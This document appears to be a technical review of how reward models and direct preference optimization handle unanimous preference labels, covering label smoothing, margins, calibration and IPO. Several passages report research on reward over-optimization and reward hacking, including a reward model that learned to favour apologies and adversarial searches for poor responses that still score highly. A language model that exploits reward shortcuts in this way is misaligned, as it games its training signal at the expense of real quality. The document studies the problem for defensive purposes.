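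| Share of labels for the preferred response | Best gap, no correction | Best gap, 10% lapse rate | Best gap, smoothing to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 | 1.82 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 4.49 | 2.15 |
| 99% | 4.60 | infinite | 2.77 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 2.94 |

The lapse rate widens every gap by attributing some of the contrary labels to accident, while smoothing adds disagreement that isn't in the data and so narrows every gap.

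A lapse rate protects the model from isolated mistakes. Suppose training has produced a gap of 10 and a label contradicts it. In the ordinary model, the loss on that label is 10, and the label pushes the gap down with almost full force. With the lapse rate, the loss is about 3 and the downward push is less than a thousandth as strong. This helps if the annotator pressed the wrong button, but if the annotator really preferred the other response, the model has lost one of the few things that could have corrected an exaggerated gap.

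Smoothing replaces the infinite gap with a finite one set in advance. With a target of 0.95, the gap is 2.94 whether a pair has one label or a thousand unanimous labels, whereas with fixed pseudo-counts it would keep growing as labels were added. If the network can fit every pair, a trivial spelling correction and the removal of dangerous medical advice also get the same gap of 2.94. Raising the target to 0.99 would raise both gaps to 4.60.

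Soft labels can also vary from pair to pair. For the first stage of its training, Command A used an ensemble of reward models to relabel about 4 million comparisons, and its loss accepts intermediate targets. Varying the targets can preserve differences between pairs, but targets that come from other reward models also carry over those models' errors about preference strength.

### Repeated labels, grades and margins

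Developers need more than a single choice per pair to learn how strong a preference is, and the simplest way to get it is to ask several annotators about the same pair. Five labels will all agree 24 per cent of the time if the pair's true choice probability is 75 per cent, 59 per cent of the time if it is 90 per cent, and 95 per cent of the time if it is 99 per cent. Five labels can therefore help to distinguish close decisions from clear ones, but not clear decisions from very clear ones.

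Who gives the extra labels also matters. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each annotator has a fixed bias and would always make the same choice, so all the randomness comes from which annotator sees the pair. On that assumption, asking the same person again would add nothing, but asking other people would measure how widely they agree. Sun and colleagues also argue for comparing responses to different prompts, which could connect pairs that would otherwise stay isolated.

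Developers can also ask annotators for a grade, such as "slightly better" or "much better". A developer could turn these grades into training targets of 0.60 and 0.95, which correspond to gaps of 0.41 and 2.94. The grades add information about which preference is stronger, but the ratio of about seven between the gaps comes from the developer's choice of targets. If the target for "much better" were 0.99 instead, the ratio would be about eleven.

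Developers more often use grades to set a margin, an amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the other's. The usual loss is

−ln σ(gap − margin)

With a margin, the loss still falls as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The margin only lets the gap get larger before the push to widen it weakens. For a single pair, the gap after long training is roughly the margin plus ln(time). After a training time of 100, the gap is 4.57 with no margin and 7.53 with a margin of 3. After a million, the gaps are 13.8 and 16.8. The difference stays about 3, but the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.2. Because the gap keeps growing either way, developers still need to stop training or add a penalty.

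Margins can be useful even when they contain no new human judgments. Wang and colleagues set them to the average gaps from their ten reward models, which improved performance on the data as a whole. On the strongest tenth, margins alone helped only a little, but combining them with soft labels worked particularly well. The formula they print subtracts the margin outside the logistic curve, where it would have no effect on training; it needs to be inside. These margins may help a network use its existing labels better, but they cannot recover differences in strength that the labels never recorded.

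*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) makes a related argument about role-playing dialogue, where some chosen responses are much better than the alternatives and others barely differ. It argues that ignoring this variation can lead to overfitting, particularly when labels are noisy. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. A judge could then report that removing the medical error matters more than correcting the spelling, even though everyone would make both changes. A single judgment of this kind shows which gap should be larger, but not how many times larger.

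### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators for an amount of money. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 judgments of how much they would pay to replace one response with another. The researchers propose training the reward model to minimize

(gap − stated amount)²

This has a finite minimum even for a pair that one person judged once, because the target is an amount and not just a choice. The annotators said each judgment took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. In one example, the annotator valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures at 6.34. In another, two accurate descriptions of the nuclear family differed by only 0.13.

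Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to identify good ones, which is a reason to doubt that all this is necessary. Their argument holds when a system picks the best of several responses to the same prompt, but it is less convincing for training, where an update that helps on one prompt may do harm on another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during one training run and found that the loss ended higher than it started for 27 per cent of them, although the average loss fell.

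The researchers tested the money judgments by training language models directly, without a separate reward model. In one experiment, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for them to say which model they preferred overall. Training on stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for ordinary labels. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7 and 33.3 per cent. This is the most direct evidence in the paper, because the researchers compared each result with the annotator's own overall preference.

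The new method had a larger advantage in a simulation, where its average true reward was 50 per cent higher than that of ordinary training. But the simulation's labels were exact reward gaps from another model, which no human annotator could supply. The benefits were smaller with real money judgments and full-scale training. The new method favoured the preferred response 51.6 per cent of the time, and ordinary training 51.1 per cent. Weighting each comparison by the stated amount raised these figures to 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. The new method did worse on differences of style, at 55.6 per cent against 66.7, as one would expect if it gave up small improvements in favour of large ones.

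The amounts are also hypothetical, and they measure strength of preference only if each pound or dollar matters equally to the annotator. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable across annotators. As with graded judgments, this would erase any real difference in how strongly people feel.

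## How lopsided pairs distort predictions about pairs nobody compared

Developers use reward models mostly to score responses that no annotator has judged. Suppose annotators have compared i with k and k with j, but never i with j. The model's gap from i to j is the gap from i to k plus the gap from k to j. If the labels on either compared pair were unanimous, that pair's gap is arbitrary, so the gap from i to j is arbitrary too.

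Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how far such errors spread. For the Bradley–Terry model, they use the rule that odds multiply along a chain:

odds of i over j = odds of i over k × odds of k over j

In their example, i beats k 99 per cent of the time in the data, and k beats j 2 per cent of the time. The odds are 99 and 1/49, which multiply to about 2, so i should beat j about twice as often as it loses. Suppose two models trained on these data both learn the 2 per cent exactly but miss the 99 per cent by about one percentage point, one too high and the other too low.

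| i over k | Gap from i to k (logits) | i over j, logistic curve | i over j, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 3.90 | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 67% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 99.5% | 95% |

The two models differ by 2 points on the pair in the data and by 49 points on the pair that nobody compared. The paper gives the last logistic figure as 0.96, and as 0.95 when it repeats the example, but its formula gives 0.995, so the printed figures slightly understate the problem. Collecting more data would not easily show which model is right, because even if the true figure were 98.01 per cent, there would be a 13 per cent chance that all of a hundred judges chose i over k.

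### When small errors matter

In the Bradley–Terry model, a small change in the probability of i over k changes the probability of i over j at the rate

p(i over j) · [1 − p(i over j)] / (p(i over k) · [1 − p(i over k)])

With the figures in the data, this is about 22. The rate is high only when i against k is lopsided and i against j is close, so two large gaps must nearly cancel. In the example, k is a poor option that loses heavily to both i and j, and the prediction of which of these two good options is better depends on how heavily each one beat k. If i beat k 99 per cent of the time and k beat j 99 per cent of the time, the odds of i over j would be 9,801 to 1, and errors of this size would hardly matter.

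Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the rate can be arbitrarily high under any smooth, symmetric link function, so Thurstone's model has the same weakness. They calculate that if both known probabilities were equally likely to take any value, the rate would exceed 2 in 7.4 per cent of cases and 10 in 0.3 per cent. High rates are probably more common in trained reward models, because their probabilities are often close to 0 or 1.

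Xu and Kankanhalli found an example in Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a large reward model. The prompt asked for a poison that would make someone ill. One response asked why the user wanted to know, and the reward model gave it a 99.93 per cent chance of beating a long, harmful answer. When they added a sentence in which the assistant was reluctant to answer, the figure fell to 98.2 per cent. The same addition lowered the figure from 95 to 44 per cent when the harmful answer was shortened.

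The added sentence had lowered the reward by 3.3, which barely changes the predicted probability that the response is preferred to a much worse answer. These figures cannot test the odds formula, because it holds for any model that gives each response a single reward. Xu and Kankanhalli leave open why a mild rewording lowers the reward this much.

### An experiment with three animals

Xu and Kankanhalli also trained language models on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99 per cent of their comparisons. The share of comparisons in which the second beat the third varied between datasets, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 points. No example compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset three times using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate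 reward model. They then asked each trained model to choose between the first and third animals 200 times, and between the second and third another 200 times.

Fairly small changes in the data took the models from almost never picking one animal to almost always picking it. A second language model, zephyr-7b-alpha, behaved similarly. When the first pair was split 50–50 instead, the models' preference for the first animal over the third changed roughly in step with their preference for the second over the third, as the formula predicts.

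Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that the swings did not always occur where the theory predicts. Under the formula, the first animal should beat the third 0 per cent of the time when the second never beats the third, 84 per cent when the second wins 5 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent when it wins 10 per cent. Almost all of the change should therefore occur as the second animal's win rate rises from 0 to 5 per cent. They suggest that the language models' existing biases and difficulties in optimization may explain the swings elsewhere.

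They also argue that the mismatch does not contradict the theory, because the theory is about the probabilities a model has learned, not those in its data. That is fair, but they tested the models on only two of the three pairs, and checking the formula requires all three. The experiment is good evidence that one-sided data can make a language model's other preferences unstable, but weaker evidence that this happens because odds multiply.

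### Robustness against strong preferences

Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers can either model strong preferences faithfully and accept fragile predictions, or weaken those preferences to make the predictions more robust. They think the first option may suit a model whose only job is to suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, and the second may suit a general-purpose model.

Label smoothing is one way to weaken strong preferences. If no learned probability on a labelled pair exceeds 95 per cent, the rate at which errors spread from that pair cannot exceed 5.3, compared with 25 at 99 per cent and 2,500 at 99.99 per cent. The resulting predictions are more stable but can still be wrong. Suppose the true gaps are 9 from i to k and 4 from j to k, so that i beats j 99.3 per cent of the time. Smoothing to 95 per cent sets both gaps at 2.94, so every model trained this way will predict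 that i beats j only half the time.

They also recommend asking judges to rank three or more options. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating each one as a choice of the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. They prove that this model is highly sensitive over a smaller region of the possible probabilities than Bradley–Terry is, and that the region shrinks as rankings get longer, though longer rankings cost more to collect.

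The proof is less reassuring than it sounds, because one region contains probabilities for pairs and the other contains probabilities for complete rankings. Given the same scale values, both models make the same prediction about i against j. Rankings help simply because a judge who ranks i, j and k has compared i with j. If k always comes last, its distance from the others is still infinite, but the judges' ordering of i and j determines the gap between those two.

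### Trading one quality for another

An arbitrary gap can also spread to other pairs through the features that responses share. Suppose a reward model scores medical answers by a weighted sum of accuracy and politeness. In some training pairs only one answer is accurate, and annotators always choose it. In others both answers are equally accurate but only one is polite, and annotators choose the polite one 70 per cent of the time. The 70–30 pairs set the weight on politeness at 0.85, the logit of 0.7, but the weight on accuracy depends on when training stops or how strong the penalty is.

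If one new answer is more accurate than another by a fifth of the full difference in accuracy but has none of the other's politeness, its reward minus the other's is 0.2 × (weight on accuracy) − 0.85.

| Weight on accuracy | Predicted choice of the accurate answer in training pairs | Predicted choice of the new answer | Gain in accuracy that offsets losing all politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 44% | 28% |
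| 6 | 99.8% | 59% | 14% |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 83% | 7% |

All three weights put every training pair in the same order, so testing how often they predict the preferred answer in similar pairs would not distinguish them. But they rank new answers differently, and a language model would learn to give up more or less politeness for the same gain in accuracy depending on which weight it was trained with. A weight of 12 may be reasonable for medical advice, or even too low, but the annotators' choices did not determine it.

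Annotators could set the weight by judging the trade-off directly. If they chose the new answer 59 per cent of the time, the weight would have to be about 6. The calculation also assumes that a fifth of the improvement in accuracy earns a fifth of the reward. Comparisons between fully accurate and fully inaccurate answers cannot test this assumption.

### Calibration at large gaps

A reward model is well calibrated if the responses it gives a 90 per cent chance of winning a comparison do win about 90 per cent of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed win rate, and average the differences.

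Xu and Kankanhalli ran two reward models on 8,552 test pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Nemotron gave one response at least a 90 per cent chance of winning in 57 per cent of the pairs, but its prediction matched the original label in only 69 per cent of those. A smaller model based on DeBERTa did so in only 18 per cent of the pairs, and its prediction matched the label in 94 per cent of those.

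Nemotron looks badly overconfident on these data, but one-sided labels are only one possible reason. Its developers combined Bradley–Terry training with regression on ratings, so they may not have intended its reward gaps as logits. Low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers suggests that the labels are also noisy.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of one-sided labels more directly. They trained two Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. One model was trained on the majority choice for each pair and the other on every annotator's label.

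| Held-out pairs | Average confidence, trained on majority choices | Average confidence, trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 79% | 67% |
| Annotators disagreed | 80% | 66% |

Reducing each pair to a single verdict does inflate the gaps, since the reward model trained on all the labels was less confident. But neither model was noticeably more confident when annotators agreed than when they disagreed. As a detector of strong disagreement, the size of the gap did slightly worse than chance in both models. Training on the dissenting labels was therefore not enough to make the gap track agreement on new pairs.

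Zhang and colleagues did better by giving each response a mean and a variance and training on whether annotators called a response slightly or significantly better. That model predicted choices about as well and detected disagreement clearly better than chance.

The size of a gap also depends on which responses developers choose to compare. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies data in which the chosen response is the best of N samples from a language model. If the rejected response is a separate random sample, the Bradley–Terry gap between two responses at percentiles u and v of the model's outputs is (N − 1) · ln(u/v). For responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the gap is 1.2 when N is 4 and 6.1 when N is 16, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The paper shows that gaps grow faster with N when more of the model's other responses rank between the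 two. It presents this as useful to developers, who can widen particular gaps by choosing the sampled responses.

*WildReward* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, a calibration error below 3 per cent on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. However, the researchers first converted gaps into confidence with the formula σ(a × gap + b), fitting a and b on half of the data. Doubling every raw gap would have halved a and left the calibration error unchanged. The result therefore suggests that larger gaps go with more reliable predictions, but it does not show that the raw gaps are the right size. WildReward also learns from ordered ratings instead of one-sided pairs.

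*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors of 10.6 and 5.2 per cent for two probabilistic reward models, against 26.7 per cent for a baseline. The two models were also much more accurate than the baseline. The test was whether the models could tell bad, normal and good responses apart, so it didn't measure how well they predict the number of people who would choose each response.

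Even a very low calibration error is little evidence that a reward model has estimated large reward gaps correctly. Gaps of 5 and 10 correspond to preference probabilities of 99.3 and 99.995 per cent, so confusing them adds at most 0.7 percentage points to the error. In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, a difference of 2 percentage points in the probability for one pair led to a difference of 49 points for another. A reward model can therefore pass a calibration test on ordinary pairs and still get the comparison between two good responses badly wrong.

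### Failure under optimization

When developers train a language model against a reward model for long enough, the reward often keeps rising after the responses have stopped improving. Researchers call this over-optimization, and some also use the term for a reward model that fits its training data but predicts poorly on other data.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* comes closest to identifying one-sided labels as the cause, since it penalizes overconfident predictions. The penalty's resistance to greater confidence is inversely proportional to the probability left for the other response, so it becomes very strong near certainty.

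Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the Bradley–Terry loss makes a network's internal representations of responses vary too much in size on new data. They say training stretches the representations because the loss always rewards a wider gap between the two responses' scores. An existing reward model, which they treated as the true judge, chose between two responses to each of 51,200 prompts. Their labels were as one-sided as possible, because each pair had a single label with no noise.

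They tested the trained reward models on new prompts, using responses from either the 17 language models that supplied the training data or four others. The score is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the reward model ranks the responses exactly as the true judge does and about 0 if its ranking is unrelated. The last three columns use new prompts and new language models.

| Reward model | New prompts, familiar language models | Standard loss | Loss that stops at a set gap | Standard loss with penalty |
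|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.616 | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.684 | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.679 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.705 | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.611 |

Responses from unfamiliar language models lowered τ by 0.07 to 0.13, and the penalty recovered at most 0.024. This suggests that unfamiliar responses lowered τ much more than large rewards did. However, the four new language models were all fairly small, while the original 17 ranged from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. The new responses may therefore have been closer in quality and harder to rank, which could explain part of the drop.

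A loss that pushed rewards further apart did worse than the standard one in every test, which supports the view that inflated rewards do harm. But the most direct remedy for excessive gaps, a loss that stopped widening each gap at a fixed bound, gave mixed results. The penalty that did best is hard to interpret. As printed, it squares the average reward of each training batch, so it pushes both rewards in a pair up or down together and affects the gap only indirectly, through the shared weights. Since τ depends only on order, none of these tests would detect gaps that were all too large by the same factor.

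Hong and colleagues then trained a language model against two of the reward models. The true judge's score stalled in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept rising with the penalized one. This is their best evidence that the choice of loss matters under optimization.

In a further test with larger reward models and a public preference dataset, the penalty shortened the language model's responses by 39 per cent and raised its length-adjusted win rate from 8.4 to 9.0 per cent. The strongest penalty tested raised the reward model's accuracy on the hardest RM-Bench pairs from 47.8 to 55.7 per cent but lowered it on the easiest from 88.4 to 81.9 per cent, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

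Other researchers mainly blame unfamiliar responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) calls errors on responses unlike the training data a primary cause of over-optimization, and proposes restricting the language model to the range of responses the reward model has learned to judge. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a language model to search for poor, unusual responses that earn high rewards. It reliably found such responses even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and adding them to the training data made reward models more robust. *reWordBench* (2025) found that small changes in wording can badly degrade reward models, much as in the poison example. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, even to kinds of rewording it had not trained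 on.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares the effects of large reward gaps and of links between comparisons. The researchers trained a simple reward layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four versions on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Two versions had fairly large reward gaps but were less accurate than a third, whose training comparisons were better connected to the test pairs. The paper treats large gaps as helpful for getting the order right if such connections exist. This is compatible with the odds formula, because a large gap can reliably show the order of two options but still give a poor estimate of how either compares with a third.

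A reward model can also learn a shortcut. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes overconfidence to noisy labels and superficial features such as length. On the hard part of RM-Bench, its method cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.488 to 0.123. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case of over-optimization in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

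Shortcuts and one-sided labels can combine. If apologies appeared only in chosen responses, the labels would put no upper limit on their weight, and an apology could make up for almost any fault in a response. But a shortcut can do damage even with a modest weight, because a language model can keep adding whatever earns the reward. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train otherwise identical reward models, some on one label per pair and others on many, and then optimize a language model against each.

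## Training a language model directly on one-sided preferences

Developers can train a language model on people's preferences without first building a reward model. They adjust the language model's own probabilities until it favours the responses that people chose. An infinite gap is more serious here because it means the language model should never give the losing response.

### Staying close to a reference model

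A language model trained only for reward would end up giving the highest-scoring response every time. Developers usually want it to stay close to a reference model, normally the same language model before preference training. They therefore maximize

average reward − τ × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability. The penalty's strength is τ, which many papers call β and which is unrelated to Kendall's τ. If the reference model gives two responses equally often, the divergence is 0.37 for a new model that gives them 90 and 10 per cent of the time, and 0.69 for one that always gives the first.

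The best model multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, as Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. For any two responses,

new odds = reference odds × e^(gap/τ)

Suppose people choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, a gap of 2.20, and the reference model gives A and B equally often and never gives any other response. The new model should give A 90 per cent of the time if τ is 1 and 55 per cent if τ is 10. If τ is 0.1, the odds of A should be about 3.5 billion to 1.

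### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 by running this formula backwards. Call the change in the log odds of two responses, from the reference model to the new one, the shift. Since the shift equals gap/τ, the gap must equal τ × shift. Substituting this into the standard reward-model loss gives

loss = −ln σ(τ × shift)

Direct training uses the language model's own probabilities in place of the rewards, so developers can train on a fixed set of comparisons without a reward model and without generating new responses during training. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) names Llama 3 and OLMo among the projects that adopted this approach.

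Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage training have the same optimum whenever some set of finite rewards fits the comparisons best. Such a set may not exist when some pairs are unanimous.

### Why the penalty gives way

If everyone chooses A over B, the Bradley–Terry gap is infinite, so e^(gap/τ) is infinite too and B's probability is zero whether τ is 0.01 or 1,000. The penalty can't prevent this because it stays finite even when B is removed entirely (0.69τ in the two-response example), while the reward for removing B has no limit. Even when the choice isn't unanimous, training strongly favours large gaps because the logit rises steeply near 100 per cent.

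The same thing happens when a preference looks unanimous only because there are few labels. Azar and colleagues give an example in which people prefer response A to response B with probability 0.8. If the reference model gives both responses equally often and τ = 1, the language model should give A 80 per cent of the time. But with three labels, there is a 51 per cent chance that all of them favour A, and the optimum is then never to give B. With only one label, there is a one in five chance that it favours B, and the optimum is then never to give A, the response most people prefer.

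Training stops before any probability reaches zero, but the shifts can still be enormous. At τ = 0.1, a gap of 2.94, which predicts a choice proportion of only 95 per cent, requires a shift of 29.4, which multiplies the odds by about six trillion. Such a shift is more plausible for long texts, because spread over 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) it comes to about 10 per cent per token.

Two-stage training has the same problem in theory, but Azar and colleagues suggest that it may be more robust in practice because reward models underfit. Regularization and limited training keep the reward gap finite, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the language model moves from the reference model. If the gap stops at 3, the odds of the preferred response rise twentyfold at τ = 1 but by only 35 per cent at τ = 10. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it. Developers can also stop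 DPO early, but DPO has only one training run to stop. In two-stage training, they can stop the reward model early and still optimize the language model fully against it.

### A bounded alternative

Azar and colleagues trace the trouble to the logit and replace it. In their general objective, a response earns the average of some increasing function of its probability of beating a response sampled from the data. If that function is the logit and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum is the same as for DPO. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The solution is then

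shift = (A's win rate − B's win rate) / τ

where a win rate is the average probability of beating a sampled response. Suppose A and B are the only responses, the data contain both equally often, and A always wins. Half the time A meets B and wins, and half the time it meets another copy of itself, which counts as one half. A's win rate is therefore 3/4 and B's is 1/4, so the log odds move by exactly 1/(2τ). With an even reference, the language model gives A 99.3 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1, 62 per cent at τ = 1 and 51 per cent at τ = 10. A larger τ now really does keep it closer to the reference.

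For other choice proportions p, the same calculation gives a shift of (p − 1/2)/τ:

| People who choose A | DPO's optimal shift × τ | IPO's optimal shift × τ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

For each recorded pair, IPO minimizes (shift − 1/(2τ))². Unlike DPO's loss, this loss rises again if the shift exceeds 1/(2τ).

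Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on bandit problems, which have a few fixed actions and no prompts. In the main test, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds. DPO learned to choose A every time at all the values of τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy, which gives each action equal probability, when τ was large. By the win-rate formula, IPO's solution at τ = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 45, 32 and 23 per cent.

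Two further tests in the paper are less convincing. In the first, the paper reports that DPO drove an action's probability to zero because the action had never won. But the printed dataset contains no comparison with that action, so DPO's loss would give no reason to change its probability. The data actually used presumably included a defeat. In the second test, the fourth of four actions beats each of the others 75 per cent of the time, while the first beats the second 99 per cent of the time and loses to the other two. The paper reports that at τ = 0.1 IPO favoured the fourth action and DPO the first, and attributes DPO's choice to the 99 per cent win rate. That can't be the explanation if all pairs are equally common, because a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks actions by total wins, and the fourth has the most.

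### The same target for every pair

IPO keeps the gap finite but does not estimate its size. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that with one label per pair, every pair has the same target, 1/(2τ). Training therefore pushes too hard on pairs that barely differ and too little on pairs that differ a lot. Label smoothing has the same drawback.

Fisch and colleagues prove that, because IPO's target is fixed, adding a label that agrees with the others can reduce the distance between the two items it compares. Suppose the data contain only the labels that A beats B and B beats C. IPO can meet both targets of 1/(2τ) exactly, which puts A and C 1/τ apart. Adding the label that A beats C reduces that distance to 2/(3τ), because the new label's target is also 1/(2τ), which is less than the original distance.

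It is also unclear how much the finite target helps real language models. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO, IPO and SLiC as members of one family of losses. SLiC's loss falls to zero once the shift reaches a set size. They confirm that DPO's logistic loss pushes gaps towards infinity when the data permit it, and that IPO and SLiC avoid this. But in their experiments, including one on summarization, the methods performed about equally well once each had its own best penalty strength. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that all three over-optimized in language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so avoiding infinite gaps was not enough to prevent over-optimization.

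### Responses that nobody compared

Both losses depend only on the odds between the two compared responses, so multiplying both probabilities by the same number changes neither loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) makes this its main objection. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 40 per cent of the time each and C the remaining 20 per cent, the data compare only A with B, and τ is 0.5. IPO then requires A to be 2.72 times as likely as B. Its loss is zero for a model that gives A, B and C 58, 22 and 20 per cent of the time, and also for one that gives them 2.7, 1 and 96.3 per cent of the time. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.09 for the first and 1.40 for the second.

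Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their proof that IPO has a single solution assumes the data cover every response the model can give. Without that coverage, there are infinitely many solutions. No preference dataset covers everything a language model can write, so the claim that IPO always keeps the model close to its reference is too strong. IPO controls only the odds between the two responses in each compared pair. Jiang and colleagues propose adding a term that trains the model on the reference model's own training data, which also restrains the probabilities of other responses.

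For DPO the result is worse. Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which each response appears in only one pair and the language model can set every response's probability separately. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever every losing response has a probability of zero and every winning response has some probability above zero, however small. Almost all the probability can go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. In this example, τ is 0.1 and the data contain one pair:

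| Model | Winner | Loser | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Sensible | 20% | 0.1% | 79.9% | 0.46 |
| Degenerate | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10³⁰ | almost 100% | 0.004 |

The last model has by far the lowest loss, although it almost never gives the response people chose. Changing τ affects how fast training approaches such a solution but doesn't rule it out.

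The loss permits this outcome, but training might never reach it, so Fisch and colleagues also examine a very simple language model that picks each word independently. If the winner is "the soup is hot" and the loser is "the soup is cold", DPO raises the probability of "hot" and lowers that of "cold". Eventually "hot" takes probability from the other words too, so the winning sentence becomes less likely while "hot hot hot hot" becomes more likely. Real language models are far more complicated, but the paper cites several studies in which preferred responses did lose probability during DPO.

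### Borrowing finite gaps from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues bring the reward model back without going back to reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model on the comparisons, then train the language model to reproduce its gaps by minimizing

(reward gap − τ × shift)²

A reward model's scores are finite, so the target is finite too. Unlike IPO's target, it can differ from pair to pair. The method, called distillation, needs no labels in its second stage, so developers can use it on pairs that nobody judged. If the pairs cover every possible response, it has the same solution as two-stage training.

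They also tried a second penalty, the KL divergence in the other direction, averaged over the reference model's responses. This penalty becomes infinite if the new model assigns zero probability to any response that the reference model gives, so it can limit even DPO. For a unanimous pair, it produces a finite shift set by the penalty's strength, much as IPO does.

The main experiment used pairs of summaries, all relabelled by a reward model acting as the true judge. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share won by the longer summary varied between sets from 20 to 80 per cent. When the shorter summary won at least half the time, every version that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO, and the best distilled from five reward models trained on data with different length biases. When the longer summary won more than 60 per cent of the time, distilling from one reward model worked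 best. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the gains over DPO were small. Another language model preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's 65.8 per cent of the time with distillation from five reward models, 65.6 per cent with distillation from one, and 64.2 per cent with DPO.

These results support distillation when the training data are biased, but they are less informative about infinite gaps. The length bias varied across the experiments, while the labels were equally one-sided throughout. Adding the reverse penalty to DPO also makes its gaps finite, yet it gave no benefit over distillation, so the reward model seems to contribute something besides finite gaps. The judge was also a reward model, which may have biased the evaluation towards methods that copy one. Distillation also copies whatever arbitrary gap the reward model has given a unanimous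 pair.

Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, object that the five-model version requires carefully constructed reward models. Their method learns from one reward model and the preference labels at the same time, without a reference model, and they report that it achieves higher average rewards than DPO or the five-model version. They are particularly concerned with pairs that have no clear winner. In about 17 per cent of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the two responses have equal scores.

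### What tied labels add

Developers usually discard tied pairs before running DPO, which leaves only the one-sided ones. But ties are informative, because if people are evenly split, the reward gap is zero and the language model should keep the reference model's odds between the two responses.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. A language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO can't represent a tie, so it treated the higher-scoring translation in a tied pair as the winner. Two variants of DPO replaced the Bradley–Terry model with models by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, which allow ties as well as wins and losses. The table gives results at τ =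 0.1 on new pairs.

| Method and training pairs | Average gap, clear pairs | Average gap, tied pairs | Standard deviation, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear only | 8.2 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied | 4.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

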